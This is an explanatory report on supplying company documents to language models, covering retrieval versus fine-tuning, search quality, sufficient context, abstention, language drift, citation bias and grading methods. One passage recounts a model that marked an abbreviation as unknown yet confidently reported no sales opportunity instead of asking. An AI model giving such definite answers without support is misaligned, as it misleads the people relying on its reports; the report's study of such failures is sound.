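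The bank's result slightly favours retrieval, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance (p = 0.018). But it is weak evidence about the two methods, because the training pairs and the indexed documents had different content, so the comparison partly measures which collection happened to contain the answers. Girotti did most of the scoring, and a colleague who also scored 30 of the questions largely agreed (a correlation of about 0.8). On three questions, the trained model scored between 7 and 10 while both retrieval systems scored zero. Two of these asked whom to contact, and Girotti explains that the details were in spreadsheets that nobody had indexed.

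For very small collections, training on varied rewrites of the documents can come close to retrieval. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained Llama-2-7B on 117 recent news articles. Training on the raw text brought modest gains. Training on up to 40 rewrites per article, generated with four different prompts, brought accuracy close to that of a system that retrieved whole articles. One prompt was for generating questions and answers, and GPT-4o generated both these and the test questions, which may have inflated the result. Without that prompt, accuracy was closer to that of a weaker retrieval system that searched 512-token chunks.

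Adding training to retrieval has helped a little or not at all. On Yang's 265 texts, with retrieval, the EntiGraph model scored 62.6% and the untrained model scored 60.4%. At ABN AMRO, retrieval scored 6.1 with or without fine-tuning. Giving the text to a stronger model made a much bigger difference. GPT-4, which Yang had not trained on the collection, scored 51.3% without the relevant article and 86.1% with the whole article.

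### Upkeep, access and side effects

Suppose the pump maker extends its approval period from 18 to 24 months. With retrieval, someone replaces the document and updates the index, and the next answer can use the new figure. Girotti points out that an outdated index produces wrong answers that the documents appear to support. A model trained on the old figure needs more training, with enough text about the new period to override the old one. If the company used rewrites, it also has to generate new ones for every document that mentions the rule.

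Deleting a document from an index means removing its passages and any stored copies. Weights contain no separate entry for each document, so the reliable way to remove one is to return to a version of the model that never trained on it and repeat the training without it. LoRA makes this easier, because the company can discard the adapter and train a new one. The ContinuousBench results suggest that a document seen only once has little effect on the model. Rewriting is meant to strengthen that effect, so the company also has to remove every rewrite of the deleted document from the training data.

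Restricting access is harder with a trained model because everyone who uses it gets the same weights. If the training text included salary bands, the model could reveal them to any employee who asks, and it may not follow an instruction to keep them secret. The company could train a separate adapter for each group of users, but that would take one training run per group. A retrieval system can check a user's permissions before it searches, and text that never reaches the model cannot leak into the answer. The company has to maintain this filter, though, and Girotti lists role-based filtering among the things that make retrieval more complicated to run.

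A retrieval system can also show its sources. The employee who asks about WP approvals can open the passage and see the exception for T7, even if the answer left it out. A trained model can generate a reference to the quality manual, but the reference comes from the same weights as the answer and may be wrong too. The company would need a separate search to check it.

Training a company's facts into a model can damage its unrelated abilities. Li and colleagues report that LoRA fine-tuning on scientific questions lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on six sets of general questions from 42.2% to 37.7%. Their method avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged and training a smaller one to supply the specialist knowledge. In tests by Abonizio and colleagues, small amounts of training raised the average score on seven unrelated tasks, though two of the seven did not improve, and larger amounts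 tended to lower it. Retrieval lowered scores on those tasks more than almost any of the training methods, because the system put recent news in front of every question, including ones about everyday physics. A system that searches only when a question needs it can avoid this, whereas altered weights affect every answer.

### What "not fine-tuned" explains

A chatbot's weights lack a company's rules because nobody fine-tuned it on the company's data, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will learn those rules. A company could fine-tune a model on thousands of polite customer replies without teaching it a single approval period. Even if the company trained the model on its manual, the model probably wouldn't learn a rule that appears there only once.

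A model also does not need fine-tuning to answer such questions. GPT-5-mini had no training on the invented world of Gu and colleagues, yet it did well on questions about that world once it had the right pages. A model fails on the pump maker's question when the 18-month rule is in neither its weights nor its input, and supplying the passage is usually cheaper than fine-tuning.

Heavy training on varied rewrites of documents or on well-chosen questions can make a model rely much less on having the documents supplied. These successes come from small collections, mostly of public text, and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A general-purpose model therefore needs a company's rules in its context unless someone has trained them into it thoroughly, and even then it needs the current document once a rule has changed.

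## How supplied documents produce an answer, and where this fails

Suppose the pump maker has indexed its quality manual, and an employee asks, "Wie lange gilt eine WP-Freigabe?" To answer "18 Monate", the system has to find a passage that gives the approval period and contains enough to settle the question. The model then has to connect "WP" with *Werksprüfung*, pick the right figure and reply in German. If the search finds nothing that settles the question, the model should decline to answer, which is called abstention. Any of these steps can fail, and the employee sees only the final answer.

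### Finding the passage

Sun and colleagues built a set of synthetic company files that tests this step at a realistic size. The files belong to an invented technology company, Redwood Inference, and include about 275,000 Slack conversations, 120,000 emails, 35,000 project tickets and 5,000 wiki pages. This mix reflects real companies, where informal messages far outnumber curated documents. Language models wrote the files from a shared company overview, a list of major projects and a staff directory. To imitate the disorder of a real company, Sun and colleagues moved some documents to the wrong folders and added near-copies with changed facts.

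Company files are hard to search partly because they resemble each other. Sun and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in the synthetic collection, 0.83 in a sample of their own company's files, and 0.69 in a collection of web pages. The pump maker's index would have the same problem. A search for the WP rule could bring up inspection reports, blank approval forms and emails about late approvals, which are on related subjects but don't give the period.

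The 500 questions fall into ten types. The largest group, 175 "basic" questions, are about something stated in a single document. Others require combining several documents, dealing with contradictions, or recognising that the collection contains no answer. Sun and colleagues compared keyword search, embedding search and an agent that searched the folders with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question. GPT-5.4 wrote and judged the answers for all three.

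| Result | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Listed facts that the answers contained (%) | 56.0 | 42.9 | 61.1 |
| Needed documents found (%) | 68.4 | 46.0 | 55.8 |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Keyword search gave the most correct answers, and the agent gave the most complete ones, probably because it could look at neighbouring files after finding a relevant one. On the basic questions, keyword search found 77.7% of the needed documents and 79.4% of its answers were correct, while embedding search found 48.6% and 50.3% of its answers were correct. The two shares are close for both methods, so GPT-5.4 seems to have answered most of these questions correctly when it had the needed document, even though about nine of the ten documents it received were irrelevant.

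Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding search performed poorly because public training text lacks company jargon, but they did not test this. They add that such text contains little writing in the style of tickets or chat messages, and that embedding search may suit broad exploration better than looking up one specific fact. It did beat keyword search on the ten "high-level" questions, by 60% to 50%, but that is a difference of only one question.

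Keyword search also did better than a general embedding model on real documents. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) used 50 questions about the documents of a scientific facility. Keyword search found 63.1% of the relevant documents within its first ten results, and the general embedding model found 52.8%. The best combination of the two methods found 65.7%. A combination that used an embedding model pretrained on text from the facility's field found 57.0%, while one that used a general model less than a third of its size found 59.9%. Because the specialised model didn't help, unfamiliar vocabulary may not be the whole problem. But text from a scientific field probably doesn't contain one facility's private abbreviations, so the result doesn't rule out the conjecture about internal vocabulary.

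*Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) tested retrieval on telecom manuals, procedures and audit records. Adding keyword search to embedding search raised the share of relevant documents among the first ten results from 63% to 71%. Using both also looks like the safer choice for the pump maker.

### When the question and the documents use different words

Vocabulary mismatch occurs when a user and a document refer to the same thing in different words. The benchmark's 125 "semantic" questions give a rough measure of how much this hurts search. Like the basic questions, each asks about a single document, but it describes the document's content indirectly and avoids its wording. The share of correct answers was lower than on the basic questions by 34.6 points for keyword search, 23.3 for the agent and 17.5 for embedding search. Embedding search had the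 smallest drop, as expected of a method meant to handle paraphrase, but it still had the lowest share of correct answers of the three.

The pump maker's employee could cause the same problem without using jargon. "Wie lange nach der Prüfung dürfen wir eine Pumpe ausliefern?" (How long after the inspection may we ship a pump?) may be the same question in practice, but it contains neither "WP" nor "Freigabe", both of which appear in the rule.

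A mismatch can also cause trouble after the search has found the right passage, because the model still has to see that the passage applies. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about fictional companies, in Japanese and in English translation. The models were given the needed passages directly, along with irrelevant ones, so a poor search could not explain the errors. Some questions require the model to see that "10 thousand yen" equals "10,000 yen", others that a 35-year-old falls under a rule for people "20 or older and under 40", or that a ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones. No model scored above 90% on the full benchmark, which also tests tables, calculations and abstention. Similarly, if an employee gives a pump's model number instead of its series, the language model has to work out whether the 12-month exception for series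 T7 applies.

Abbreviations are harder because their meaning often can't be worked out from the letters. *X-SYNTH* (Raghavan, Nychis and Murty, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to find sales opportunities in a log of what an employee had read and done on screen. One email in the log had a contract attached and the subject "Create FZ for PO". The model followed the email thread and the customer records but marked both abbreviations as unknown. Its reasoning listed possible meanings for FZ: "a document type? A system? A process step?" It then reported that there was no opportunity to file. At this company, FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record, so the email was a request to file one. Raghavan and colleagues' own system inferred the meaning from 47 earlier interactions by the same employee and made the right recommendation.

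The model recognised that it didn't know the term but still gave a definite answer instead of asking. This is one example from a company describing its own product, and the task was finding sales leads, not answering questions. Of 210 real opportunities, Claude Opus 4.6 found 9.5% unaided and 61.9% with the product. Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of that gap to internal vocabulary, but the product also selected relevant records from several days of activity, and they did not measure the two effects separately.

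The obvious remedy is to put a glossary in the model's instructions. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes trying this at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, with a GPT-4o system that answers staff questions from plant databases. Staff write "WR" for a work request and "megger the motor" for testing a motor's insulation with a Megger instrument. A request can consist almost entirely of such terms, such as one for all work requests on a piece of equipment that "caused a SDNMDI or TLOR".

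Definitions helped only partly. Nobody could list every acronym in use, some acronyms had several meanings depending on the context, and a long list of definitions distracted the model and made its answers worse. The team could attach definitions to the individual database tools instead, but then it had to repeat and maintain the same definitions in several places. De Costa and colleagues report this from practical experience and did not measure how much a glossary helps. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), a study based on interviews with companies, one participant also said that the same abbreviation often means different things in different documents.

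For the pump maker, a one-line glossary entry saying that WP means *Werksprüfung* would fix the question about approvals. But it would cause new errors if the company also sells pumps to heat pump manufacturers and its sales staff write "WP" for *Wärmepumpe*. The glossary would then need both meanings, and the model would have to infer which one applies from the rest of the question.

### Whether the passages are enough

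Once the search has run, the retrieved passages either settle the question or they don't. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. More formally, for a question Q and a context C:

(Q, C) has sufficient context ⇔ there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

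A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, and it allows the context to be wrong, so a passage that clearly gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient. Ambiguity can make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but the passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

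The definition gives some unexpected results for the pump maker. A passage stating that approvals after a *Werksprüfung* last 18 months is not sufficient for a question about "WP", because Joren and colleagues count context as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context lacks. Adding the glossary entry makes it sufficient. A passage that gives 18 months in general and 12 for series T7 is also sufficient, because it explains when each figure applies. If the system cut the document just before the exception, the remaining text would still count as sufficient, although an answer based on it would be wrong for a T7. A brochure in the same index stating that a "WP-Freigabe" for heat pumps lasts 24 months also counts as sufficient.

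To study this on a larger scale, Joren and colleagues needed to label passages automatically as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. People first labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, many of them difficult cases in which the text was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels in 93% of cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the passages contained the reference answer. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label three public test sets. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which asks about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only about 44% in MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts.

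The table shows the percentage results for models on the hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. With so few questions, a single answer shifts a figure by nearly two points.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
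| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Models gave some wrong answers even with sufficient context, so a better search would not remove every error. Some of these errors came from questions that required combining facts or doing arithmetic. With insufficient context, models abstained on half to three fifths of the questions and answered many of the others wrongly.

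On the three public test sets, the three strongest models answered 67–89% of questions correctly with sufficient context and still answered 33–61% correctly without it. Joren and colleagues examined how models could be right without sufficient context. Some questions had only two or three possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest. Public test sets offer many such chances, but with a private rule like the 18 months, a model without sufficient context can be right almost only by a lucky guess.

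### Abstaining less once documents are supplied

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence, including text that doesn't answer the question.

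Some of this fall is desirable, because the supplied documents often do contain the answer. The wrong answers that models gave with insufficient context are worrying. Joren and colleagues did not report how often the models would have declined to answer the same questions without documents, so the numbers don't show how many of the wrong answers the documents caused.

An obvious fix would be to refuse whenever the context is insufficient, but that would also throw away the correct answers that models give in such cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals in a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer is wrong: an automatic label for whether the context is sufficient, and the answering model's own estimate that it is right. The system abstains if the resulting score falls below a threshold. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

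coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers is usually correct. Using both signals instead of confidence alone raised that share by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The pump maker could set a high threshold for inspection rules, where giving the wrong inspection period does more harm than referring the user to the quality department.

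Training models to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, after replacing the answers in a fifth of the training examples, all with insufficient context, with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the fine-tuned model abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before the training, and gave more wrong answers.

These were 2024 models, and later results suggest that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. When the instructions merely introduced the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it did not cover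 something, reduced these rates to 0% and 6% respectively. Llama then also withheld an answer on 7% of the covered parts.

After that instruction, most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, where a text said that "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test, the answer said that the required score is 6.5. If the pump maker's manual said that approvals are "in general" valid for 18 months, a chatbot could leave out "in general", the only hint that exceptions exist. Mohammadi tested only 30 cases, all written by one person, and only two models, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

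Recognising that a collection has no answer may now be the easier part. In the company benchmark, 20 questions had no answer in the files, and GPT-5.4 handled all 20 correctly with each of the three search methods. But current models still vary widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, without retrieval. When the correct answer was among the options, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of responses, the Claude models on 36–48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

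These questions tested knowledge rather than reading, so the results don't predict how often a chatbot with documents will decline to answer. They do suggest that the pump maker should recheck how often its chatbot declines whenever it changes models, because a new model may decline far more or far fewer questions even with the same documents and instructions.

### Missing and misleading passages

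An instruction to abstain tells the model to check whether it has enough information, but a passage can contain enough information and still be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) separated missing information from false information by testing the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" version, all five were on topic but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, one was a genuine passage in which a script had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and the other four again lacked the answer. For example, the script changed the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer in one passage and left the rest of the text unchanged.

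The experiment used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, of which 532 allowed a clean replacement, and three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Setiawan counted any answer to a misleading set as a failure, because the test measured whether a model would abstain:

failure rate = questions answered / questions on which the model should abstain

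When explicitly told to abstain if the passages were not enough, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing from the passages. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6%, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted wrong name, date or number, and only 3% were correct. The table compares this instruction with other methods, averaged over models and test sets.

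| Method | Answered with a misleading passage (%) | Answered with good passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the passages are not enough | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether they are enough | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's closed-book answer | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if a separate classifier finds that a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 |

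Reasoning about whether the context was sufficient hardly helped. By Joren and colleagues' definition, a clear but false passage is sufficient context, so a model that concludes it has enough information is right. The two methods that compare the passages with the model's own memory caught many more false passages, but also discarded many correct answers that the model had drawn from good passages.

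That comparison would help little with a company's private rules. Both methods use the answer from the passages when the model has no confident closed-book answer, and no outside model contains the pump maker's approval period. If the model gives a confident closed-book answer of 24 months for a heat pump WP approval, the comparison could even lead it to reject the correct 18 months. A company would need a different check, such as a date and status on every document, so that the search can leave out rules no longer in force.

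The experiment provides little evidence about larger models, and all the questions were in English. It is debatable whether a model should abstain when the only relevant passage is fluent, plausible and false, since a careful person with no other source might believe it too. The case is easier when the correct version is also available. In the company benchmark, GPT-5.4 with keyword search correctly answered 90% of the 20 questions about documents that contradicted each other. An outdated manual is therefore probably more dangerous when the pump maker's index doesn't also contain the new version.

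### Answers in the wrong language

Many companies store documents in several languages. The pump maker's manual is in German, but the company may also index English standards and suppliers' data sheets. A model that receives a German question with English passages may reply in English, which is called language drift. Li, Xu and Xie (2025) measured this in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by changing only the language of the passages. They translated 1,000 questions from each of three test sets, along with all the accompanying material, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They gave the questions to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction to answer in the language of the question.

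The effect was largest for Chinese. On HotpotQA, LLaMA3-8B replied in Chinese to 92.0% of Chinese questions when the passages were also Chinese, but to only 68.4% when they were English. When the models drifted into another language, it was mostly English, often even when neither the question nor the passages were English. Many of the drifted answers had the right content, and translating them into Chinese raised their word overlap with the reference answers from 0.182 to 0.263, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Xu and Xie conclude that the models understood the task but switched languages while generating, because English tokens are so common in training text. Four worked examples in the question's language improved the answers but made drift more frequent.

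Their remedy adjusts the model's raw score z for each token before it chooses the next one:

new score = 1.1 × z for tokens of the question's language, 0.9 × z for tokens of other languages, z for digits and punctuation

The adjustment starts after the first five tokens and needs no training. The table shows the percentage of LLaMA3-8B's answers that were in the question's language when the passages were in English, before and after the adjustment.

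| Language of the question | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | DuReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 68.4 → 90.6 | 63.9 → 91.8 | 84.2 → 95.2 |
| Arabic | 85.4 → 96.4 | 90.0 → 98.8 | 88.2 → 96.7 |
| Russian | 80.2 → 95.4 | 81.9 → 94.1 | 84.3 → 94.4 |

Banning tokens of other languages outright worked worse. For Chinese questions with English passages, it shortened the model's reasoning from about 104 tokens to 39 and lowered the quality of the answers.

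The study tested only two small models and did not test German. Drift may be rarer in German because it is well represented in training text, but the remedy would be harder to apply. Li, Xu and Xie sort tokens into languages partly by their characters, which works for Chinese, Arabic and Russian. German and English share an alphabet and many word pieces, so a system would need another way to tell them apart. If the pump maker's chatbot drifted, it might reply that the "factory inspection approval" lasts 18 months. The figure would be right, but an employee who searched the manual for that English phrase would not find the rule.

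### Which document the model cites

Language can also influence which source a model points to. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested six open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They had a stronger model write short reports with citations from English documents and kept 792 statements whose citations passed two automatic checks. Each test model then received a question, the documents and one of these statements, and had to generate the number of the document that supported it. Ki and colleagues translated only that supporting document into another language, left the others in English, and measured how often the model still gave the right number:

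Δ(language) = citation accuracy in that language − citation accuracy in English

For English questions, all six models cited correctly less often when the supporting document was in another language. The average drop was 8.1 percentage points for Spanish, 8.8 for French, 18.0 for Bengali and 23.9 for Swahili. The largest model, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a citation accuracy of 85.9% when the document was in English and 74.1% when it was in Chinese. The drop was generally largest when the supporting document was in the middle of the input. In a test on 231 questions with one relevant and one irrelevant document, the models made more errors when the relevant document was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English.

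The models may read languages like Swahili less well, which could explain some of this without any preference for English. That explanation fits less well with the results for questions in other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the supporting document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. The models therefore seem to favour documents in the same language as the question, which for English questions means English ones. The documents were machine translations, and Ki and colleagues did not test German or the strongest commercial models.

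If the same pattern holds for German, it would help the employee who asks about WP approvals in German, because the rule is in German and the distracting data sheets are in English. But if a colleague at a foreign subsidiary asks "How long is a WP approval valid?", the chatbot might still get the 18 months from the German manual but cite an English data sheet that doesn't mention the period. The colleague could not then confirm the answer by opening the source.

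## Why correct answers fail when compared with a reference answer

Suppose the pump maker's search works and the chatbot answers the question about WP approvals with "Anderthalb Jahre, bei der Baureihe T7 nur zwölf Monate" (a year and a half, only twelve months for series T7). The reply is correct and more complete than the stored reference answer, "18 Monate". Whether it passes the developers' test depends on the grader. One common grader gives it a lower score than the wrong reply "12 Monate".

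### Comparing words

Exact match gives an answer full marks if it is identical to one of the reference answers, and zero otherwise. For a system's answer *c* and a set of references *A*:

EM(c, A) = 1 if c ∈ A, otherwise 0

Graders usually normalise both texts first, for example by ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues also ignored "a", "an" and "the", a rule that doesn't cover German articles such as "der" and "die". Even so, when they scored one human answer to each test question against the other human answers, only 77.0% were an exact match. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

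Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It ignores word order and, for an answer *c* and a reference *a*, computes

F1(c, a) = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in c + tokens in a)

If there are several references, the highest score counts. The chatbot's correct reply has nine words, the reference has two, and they share only "Monate", so the score is 2 × 1 / (9 + 2) = 0.18. The wrong reply "12 Monate" shares the same word but has only two words, so it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50.

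Containment accepts an answer if it contains a reference answer anywhere. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used this looser rule because language models tend to give long replies. The table shows how the three graders score five replies against "18 Monate".

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Monate | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Die Freigabe gilt 18 Monate (the approval is valid for 18 months) | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
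| Anderthalb Jahre, bei der Baureihe T7 nur zwölf Monate | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 12 Monate | no | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 24 Monate, nicht 18 Monate (24 months, not 18 months) | no | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

No F1 threshold separates the correct replies from the wrong ones. Adding "anderthalb Jahre" to the references would let the third reply pass the containment check, but would raise its F1 only to 0.36, still below that of "12 Monate".

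*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian et al., 2022) gives similar cases from SQuAD. "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", while "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different claim. The number of references also affects the score. The same answers from BiDAF, an older question-answering system, averaged an F1 of 73.3 with one reference per question and 80.8 with all the references, about three per question.

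### Comparing meaning

Embedding similarity can give credit for a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. The grader computes the cosine similarity of the answer's embedding *u* and the reference's embedding *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, compared the cosine similarity of answer embeddings with a cross-encoder, a model that reads both answers together and outputs one similarity score. Their tests included 425 pairs of German answers, 137 of which had no words in common. On those 137, F1 was always 0, so it had no correlation with human ratings of similarity. The correlation was 0.39 for cosine similarity, 0.49 for the cross-encoder and 0.64 between human raters.

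Both answers in each German pair came from people who had answered the same question correctly, so the test does not show how the methods treat wrong answers. The correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.31 on pairs of a reference answer and a system's answer to an English question, again with no shared words.

Grading by cosine similarity also requires a passing threshold. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that, on the same sentence pairs, a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one embedding model and 0.189 with another. A threshold that works for one model can therefore be useless for another.

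Small changes that reverse a meaning are another difficulty. According to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversing a statement seemed to move its embedding less than restating it faithfully in all 180 cases. Much of this was an artefact of word overlap, because a reversal usually changes one word while a restatement replaces many. When the test statements had similar word overlap, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So embeddings do register reversals, but a grader cannot control how many words an answer shares with the reference. The wrong answer "12 Monate" differs from the reference by one token, while the correct answer "anderthalb Jahre" differs by every token, so the artefact could well affect the pump maker's scores.

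Answer-equivalence models are trained on human judgments of whether one answer can replace another. Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether a candidate gave at least the same relevant information as the reference without adding anything misleading or excessive. This definition is deliberately one-sided, so an answer that adds a relevant exception, such as the one for T7, deserves full credit. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that failed exact match. BEM, a model trained on such judgments, agreed with the raters on about 90% of test pairs, compared with 83% for F1 with a tuned threshold. However, BEM was trained only on answers copied out of a passage, and Bulian and colleagues noticed that it generally accepted answers from generative models that were more specific than the reference, even though the added detail could be invented.

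Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, built a grader called CAP on natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CAP turns the question and each answer into a full statement, one for the reference (s_g) and one for the system's answer (s_p), then tests both directions:

D(s₁ → s₂) = P(s₂ follows from s₁) + 0.30 × P(neither)

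CAP = 0.85 × D(s_g → s_p) + 0.15 × D(s_p → s_g)

Yotkova and colleagues sorted answers into eight classes, from exact matches to contradictions, and measured how often each grading method gave the better of two answers a higher score. Guessing would do so in 50% of pairs. Word-overlap measures did so in 52–55%, BERTScore, which compares token embeddings, in 56%, and CAP in 78%. One class contains answers that are correct but different from the reference, such as another set of cities in reply to "Name three cities in Europe". Even a perfect comparison of meanings could not confirm such an answer, because nothing in the reference supports it.

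### A language model that sees the reference

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the system's answer, and returns a verdict based on rules that developers write in ordinary language. In *SanSi* (2026), the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose from "correct", "partial", "hedged" (several candidates, one of them right) and "wrong", and only "correct" earned credit. An equivalent answer with extra detail counted as correct, so the reply about WP approvals would probably pass. A broader or narrower answer counted as partial.

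The judge in *SanSi* accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly and rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had paired with a different question. These checks rule out gross failure, but they cover the easiest cases and don't show how the judge treats a correct answer that differs from the reference.

Studies that compare language-model judges with people usually find good agreement. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people graded eight models' answers to questions from four reading tests. The average correlation with the human grades was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Exact match rejected "93.5%", for example, where the reference answer was "93.5".

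Ho and colleagues calculated the 0.85 from 161 of 200 questions, after removing those with wrong references. The human graders for Badshah and Sajjad judged answers partly by whether they matched the references. High agreement in such studies shows that a judge can recognise an answer as equivalent to the reference, but not whether it accepts correct answers that the reference leaves out.

Giving the judge a reference still helps. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that judges without one agreed poorly with human grading. But a judge that relies on the reference also takes over its gaps, sometimes by design. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested models on questions about company filings and used three LLM judges, which they instructed to use only the reference answer or the supplied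 context and no outside knowledge. That keeps a judge from inventing reasons, but if a reference omits a valid answer, all three judges have the same reason to reject it. (Judges do sometimes override the reference, with mixed results.)

### Why correct answers miss the reference

Bulian and colleagues trace concern about incomplete references back to Voorhees and Tice, who in 2000 used string patterns to accept variants of an answer and acknowledged the patterns' limits. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on early language models' scores. They checked 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 Natural Questions items, using a search engine where necessary. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 12.6% on exact match without worked examples in its prompt, but people judged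 71.4% of its answers correct.

Human judging also changed the ranking. The system with the highest exact-match score, 53.2%, had a human-judged accuracy of 73.1%. InstructGPT with 64 worked examples scored only 33.9% on exact match but 75.8% with human judges, the highest of any system. Its exact-match score was much higher with the examples than without them, probably because they taught it to answer in short phrases.

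Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected and found that about half (50.3%) were paraphrases in a broad sense, including longer forms of a name and full sentences containing the right date. Better graders reduced the number of rejected correct answers from 493 to 217 with BEM and to 137 with GPT-4.

Another 15.0% gave a different level of detail from the reference. "1960" and "July 4, 1960" both answer the question of when the 50th star was added to the US flag. In the pump maker's case, an employee might mention that an approval dates from September 2026, and the chatbot might reply that it runs until March 2028. That is probably more useful than "18 Monate", but a grader has to add 18 months to September 2026 to see that the two answers agree.

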